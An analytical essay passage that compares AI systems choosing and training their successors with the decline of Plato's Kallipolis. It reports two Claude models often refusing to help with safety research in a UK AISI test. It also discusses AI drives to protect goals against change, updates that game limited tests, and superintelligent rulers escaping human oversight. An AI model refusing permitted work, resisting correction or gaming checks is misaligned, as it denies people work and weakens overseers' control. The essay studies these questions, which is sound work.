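The examples are occasional and come from a single model, so they do not show that AI systems in general are trying to shape their successors. But they give developers a reason to follow Højmark and Newman's advice and examine models throughout training, because a test of the finished model comes after its tendencies have formed.

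### How far the comparison with Kallipolis holds

The comparison is closest when AI systems test their successors. If a model with poor judgement helps choose the training data and grade the results, it may approve a successor with equally poor judgement, which then grades the next one. Good intentions would not prevent this, just as they did not stop Plato's philosophers from mistiming the marriages.

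Running many copies of the same judge would help less than using many independent judges. Suppose a judge picks the better of two possible successors 60% of the time. A majority of 101 such judges would be right about 98% of the time if they made their mistakes independently. A company can easily run 101 copies of one model, but the copies will tend to make the same mistakes, so their majority may do little better than a single copy. The rulers of the declining city had the same problem, since they had all received the same poor education.

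AI developers' models can be tested by outside organisations such as METR and the British government's AI Security Institute, whereas Kallipolis had nobody outside its ruling class to test the rulers. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no case of sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to help with the safety research. These human evaluators do not descend from the models they test, so a fault shared by a whole line of models need not affect their judgement.

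Evaluators such as METR depend on AI companies for access. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR takes no payment for its evaluations but receives access to models and free use of them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, but other researchers cannot check those conclusions against the removed evidence.

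Developers can also keep old models and run them again, which makes slow drift much easier to detect. A stored model will answer today's questions as it would have when it was new. By the time the rulers of Kallipolis began to quarrel, everyone who had arranged the first bad marriages was dead, and nobody could compare the new rulers with the old ones. Suppose honesty falls by one point on a test in each generation, and the test can detect only differences of four points or more. A developer who compares each model only with the one before will never notice the decline, but comparing the tenth successor with the original would reveal a fall of ten points.

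The method works only for tendencies that both models can display. If the old model could not run a long project, there is no record of how honestly it would have run one. Tests also become less useful as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to building AI are getting harder to measure. The method also cannot detect a change in honesty if nobody thought to test for it.

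AI succession is also faster, with companies releasing new models every few months, whereas at least a century passes in Plato's story between the first mistimed festival and the quarrel among the rulers. One human tester can therefore follow many generations of models and remember the early ones. But a fault can also pass through many generations before a slow investigation is finished, and the faster AI does its share of the research, the less time people have for theirs.

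A developer can also keep the old model in service and refuse to release the new one. Plato's elders seem not to have had this choice. The city had to have rulers, so they put the best of a poor generation into office. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits on how capable their models may become. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor what its models do to a set standard.

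In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal on the company's behalf and wrote that the world must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He also pointed out drawbacks in Pachocki's suggested measure, which records how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The measure does not reflect the later training that teaches a model to be honest and harmless. A company could use a limit based on this measure to decide when to stop and examine a successor's values, but it would need other tests for the examination.

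## Whether an AI system could guarantee its successors' values

According to the Muses, everything that comes into being must perish. Some AI researchers think software could come close to being an exception, because an advanced system would want to keep its goals and would have better ways of passing them on than any human ruler. The desire alone cannot be enough, since the rulers of Kallipolis also wanted good successors.

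### Why a system would protect its goals

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost any advanced AI system would try to stop others from changing its goals. A system that ranks possible futures by its present goal will usually rank a future in which it keeps that goal above one in which it has a different goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot, which would resist a change that made it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. For the same reason, it would try to give any successor it built the goal of playing chess.

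The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defended a broader version of this idea, the instrumental convergence thesis. As LessWrong's *Basic AI drives* summarises it, a few goals are useful steps towards almost any final goal, so all advanced AI systems will pursue them. Bostrom included keeping one's final goal intact as one of these steps.

The chess robot's reasoning has exceptions. A system will accept new goals if refusing would harm its old ones more. One that faces destruction may agree to changes that save part of what it cares about, and a very poor one may take payment to promote a marketer's products. The better side in the quarrel that produced timocracy made a similar bargain. So a system that protects its goals sensibly could still lose them through a series of reasonable concessions.

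The argument also assumes that a system has a definite goal that it consults when making choices. A language model's tendencies are spread across billions of parameters, so it has no such goal to copy into a successor.

### Löb's theorem

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) looked for a way to guarantee that an AI system's goals pass to its successors. They studied agents that approve building successors much like themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The strictest kind of agent acts only when it can prove from fixed axioms that an action serves its goal. If every agent in the line did this, the goal ought to be preserved.

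A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to such a guarantee. It applies to any formal system that can do ordinary arithmetic and describe its own proofs. To show that its own proofs can be trusted, such a system would have to prove "if this system proves P, then P is true" for every statement P. Löb showed that it can prove this only for statements it can already prove. If it could prove this for "0 = 1", for instance, it could also prove that 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

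An agent runs into this theorem when it considers building a successor that reasons as it does:

1. The successor will act whenever it proves, from the same axioms, that an action serves the goal.
2. The first agent cannot work out all these actions in advance. If it could, it would have little need of a successor.
3. It therefore needs a general proof that whatever the successor proves to be good really is good.
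4. Because they share the same axioms, this amounts to a system vouching for itself. The first agent can do that only for actions it can already prove good.

One repair is to give the first agent an extra axiom stating that everything provable from the successor's axioms is true. The first agent can then approve the successor, but the successor lacks the extra axiom, so it can approve only an agent with weaker axioms than its own. If the first agent starts with five such axioms, each covering the level below, its fifth successor has none and cannot approve anyone. Each generation can prove less than the one before, even though none has made a mistake.

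Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two of their constructions, in which an endless line of agents can each justify activating the next without their powers of proof falling below a set level. It also suggests a simpler remedy of letting the new agent prove theorems but not act. This is safer, but the old agent stays in charge, so no succession takes place.

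Too much trust causes a different problem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that must reason about themselves as part of the world, describes the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button eventually and trusts its successor to see to this, so it leaves the button alone. The successor reasons the same way about the next agent, and nobody ever presses the button.

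*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reflect on their own reasoning, and presents two that stay consistent. A consistent logic is necessary for trusting a successor, but it does not show that the successor deserves trust.

### Trust without proof

An agent might avoid the obstacle by settling for high probability instead of proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

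In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) designed a reasoner of this kind, called a logical inductor. It gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises it as it computes. They compare it to a stock market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. The prices must not let any efficient trader make unlimited profits at limited risk.

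Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a reasoner learns to trust its own later opinions. Roughly, if it learns that it will one day think a statement more than 95% likely, it gives the statement a probability of at least 95% now, even if it had thought the statement improbable. It makes an exception for paradoxes, such as the sentence "my later self will give this sentence a probability below 50%". If the present self knows that the later self will give this sentence exactly 50%, it knows the sentence is false and should not adopt that probability. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the trust therefore holds only when the present self's knowledge of the later probabilities is slightly imprecise.

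A logical inductor also comes to trust its axioms. It learns to expect no contradiction in proofs up to any length that a computer program could specify, but it never becomes certain that there is no contradiction at all. It seems reasonable to trust a successor in the same way, though this trust doesn't guarantee the successor's values.

The theorems hold only in the long run, and nobody can calculate how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A more important limitation for succession is that the reasoner is trusting itself after further thought, not a successor with a different design. The theorem is also about beliefs, and two agents can agree on every fact while wanting different things.

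Demski and colleagues study choices as well as beliefs, and ask when an agent would want to alter its own later decisions. In the simplest case, the agent chooses one plan for every situation it might face. They prove that such an agent gains nothing by altering itself, as long as the world responds only to what it does and not to how it thinks. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one choice, so it has no later decisions to trust.

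An agent that decides one case at a time can end up with a worse result than it could have had, as the two-button example shows. The agent chooses between red and green twice, and the experimenter wipes its memory of the first choice in between. The agent gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing for one of each. If it thinks the other choice will be red with probability *p*, then red is worth 5*p* dollars on average and green is worth 10(1 − *p*), so it will choose red if *p* is more than two thirds. It can therefore choose red both times and get $5 instead of $10, although each choice makes sense given what it expects of the other.

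Their first theorem about such agents assumes that traps of this kind do not arise, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". Even a perfect theorem would show only that an agent will not deliberately change its values, and the agent could still change them by accident.

### Can a program test every successor?

An AI system that cannot prove its successor is good can still test it. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) studied automatic "gates", programs that examine a proposed update and always finish with a yes or a no. They proved that if an update can be any program, no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

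The proof constructs an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Even a randomized gate has more than a one-third chance of error on some update.

The theorem allows for a gate that never accepts a bad update, provided it also rejects some good ones, as a gate that rejects every update does. Developers who care more about preserving a system's values than about improving it could choose a very strict gate, though they might fall behind competitors who did not.

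In practice, developers test a limited number of updates for a limited time. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can then choose correctly only as measured by the limited test. They construct a series of updates in which the test score rises every time while true performance falls. For example, a test might cover only the first hour of a ten-hour job. If each update gains one point in the first hour and loses two in the other nine, ten updates raise the test score by ten points and make the system ten points worse overall.

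### Keeping the original

Another approach is to preserve the original system instead of perfecting its replacements. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could keep an institution's values in force for millions and perhaps trillions of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They claim this is feasible, not that it is likely.

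Past institutions changed because foreigners intervened, subjects rebelled, technology and society developed, and leaders aged and died. They also had to rely on people, who always have some aims of their own. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a later release of the same paper, explains how AI might remove most of these causes. AI workers could share the institution's goals and would not age. If the institution also dominated the world's economy and armies, it could watch for rebels and stop them from building dangerous weapons.

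Digital copying would protect its records. Imagine three copies of a yes-or-no entry, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. A majority vote gives the wrong answer only if at least two copies are wrong:

- exactly two wrong: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 = 0.000297
- all three wrong: 0.01³ = 0.000001

The total is 0.000298, or about 0.03%. With five copies it falls to about 0.001%.

The copies need regular repair. If each copy has a 1% chance of flipping in every generation, correcting all three by majority vote each generation keeps the chance of losing the entry within a hundred generations to about 3%. If nobody compares them until the hundredth generation, the majority will be wrong about 40% of the time.

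Unlike the rulers of Kallipolis, an institution that kept adding copies could reduce its risk as fast as it liked, but only if the copies' errors were independent. If the same faulty update reaches all the copies, they will agree on the wrong answer.

### Exact records and new situations

A perfect record of a value does not settle how to apply it. Finnveden and colleagues imagine preserving, among other goals, the principle that future decisions should be made democratically. The wording could survive unchanged for a million years, but if a company can make a million copies of a digital mind in an afternoon, someone still has to decide whether each copy gets a vote. Plato proposed the Nocturnal Council to address the same difficulty with written law.

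Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose storing whole minds instead of just rules. When something unforeseen happened, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI and ask what it thought. The copy's values would have had no chance to drift.

But the fresh copy would know nothing about the current world, so whoever briefed it could influence its answer by choosing what to mention. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several copies in different ways and having them debate the answer, with some copies advising on how to brief the others. This would expose a careless briefing, but it might not help with a question so new that the original mind had no settled view of it, because the institution would then be forming new values rather than preserving old ones.

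They admit that an AI that stores its values as many habits and intuitions, as people do, might change as it learns. A very cautious institution could forbid any reasoning that might shift its values, or even halt technological progress. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could nearly eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. That seems plausible for an institution willing to stop learning, but much less so for one that wants to keep its values while still making discoveries.

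The method also needs a first system with the right values, because copying would preserve the founders' mistakes along with their wisdom. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such a system reliably.

Even a successful lock-in would be consistent with the Muses' claim that everything that comes into being decays. Finnveden and colleagues expect it to end when the universe runs out of usable energy, if aliens do not end it first. *Until the stars burn out* suggests that it might end sooner if the AI maintained the locked-in state only as a means to some other goal, because a smarter AI might find a better means. The paper calls even a lock-in of "only" 100 billion years quite scary.

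### Is permanence desirable?

Wanting liberal democracy to last is a good reason to want some kind of stability, but the methods that provide it could also preserve a tyranny, or values whose faults nobody has noticed yet. If a society that approved of slavery had been able to make its values permanent, later generations could not have corrected them.

Whether to fix today's values permanently depends largely on how well societies correct their own mistakes. Suppose that each century, a society with good values has a 5% chance of losing them and one with bad values has a 20% chance of reforming. In the long run, a society will have good values about 80% of the time (0.20 ÷ 0.25), so making today's values permanent would be better only if they were more than 80% likely to be good. If the chance of reform were only 1%, the long-run figure would drop to about 17% (0.01 ÷ 0.06), and the case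 for permanence would be much stronger.

Nobody knows the real figures, which is a reason to wait, since a society can make its values permanent later but cannot undo that choice once made. However, waiting may not be possible for long. Forethought's *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI abilities, will begin within ten years. Many new ways of making institutions last would then follow in quick succession.

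A good permanent ruler might still be objectionable. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligent AI with limited powers of government. People can safely delegate power to central banks and courts because they can judge the results and take the power back. Both abilities require that rulers not be vastly more intelligent than the people they rule. Rost argues that without these abilities, the usual safeguards begin to fail together, because they all depend on human oversight of the ruler.

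Better institutions might limit the AI's scope and help the arrangement survive shocks, but Rost thinks two other problems need new political theory. Citizens could not follow the reasons for the AI's decisions and would have no effective way to contest those decisions. Rost draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. The Socrates of the *Republic* would have disagreed, but Plato came closer to Rost's view in the *Laws*.

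### Handing over to reflective AI

People could hand power to AI systems that keep trying to improve their own values, rather than fix a set of values. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog made this case in an essay that Forethought published in 2026, arguing that people are unlikely to get the most important moral questions right by themselves and should eventually leave the big decisions to AI systems that reason well about ethics. One reader replied that the essay overlapped with their own thesis, "ASI as Philosopher Kings" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence).

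The author favours a handover only if there are good guarantees that the AI is intelligent, reflective and virtuous. In a follow-up, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at perhaps 60% that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions.

One of the methods in the follow-up closely resembles the succession of rulers in Kallipolis. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether they agree with the graders. The best systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce. That is often true for people, but current models have done poorly at judging research proposals, and philosophy offers even fewer ways to check an answer. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that graders might eventually stop recognising work better than their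 own, or that different lines of AI philosophers might keep getting more skilled without ever agreeing.

A second method, which the follow-up credits to Carl Shulman, would train several AI systems to reason by different principles. Developers would test which system did best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask that system about ethics. This would give them some evidence from outside ethics for choosing which system to trust. But the post acknowledges that a system could forecast very well and still start from the wrong moral intuitions.

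Readers of the original essay raised other objections. One asked for the most recent moral truth anyone had discovered, with evidence. The essay's answer was that if there are no moral truths, AI could work out a compromise between reasonable views. Another reader, who had voted for Brexit, doubted that anyone had enough data on what people value. Other people kept telling this reader the reasons for that vote and were always wrong, and the reader did not see how even a superintelligence could do better from a single vote.

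The most serious objection was about who controls the AI. Governments and a few companies can rewrite their systems at will, so one of them could build a virtuous AI, wait for people to hand over power, and then change it. Whoever did this would control every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog replied that an AI controlled by a state or corporation presumably wouldn't be virtuous. This doesn't answer the objection, because the AI could be virtuous until someone changed it.

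Another reader noticed a conflict between guaranteeing an AI's values and letting it reflect on them. The handover is supposed to go to an AI that shares human values, but the reason for the handover is that those values may be wrong. If the AI discovers that they are wrong, it must either keep them anyway or give up the values that led people to trust it.
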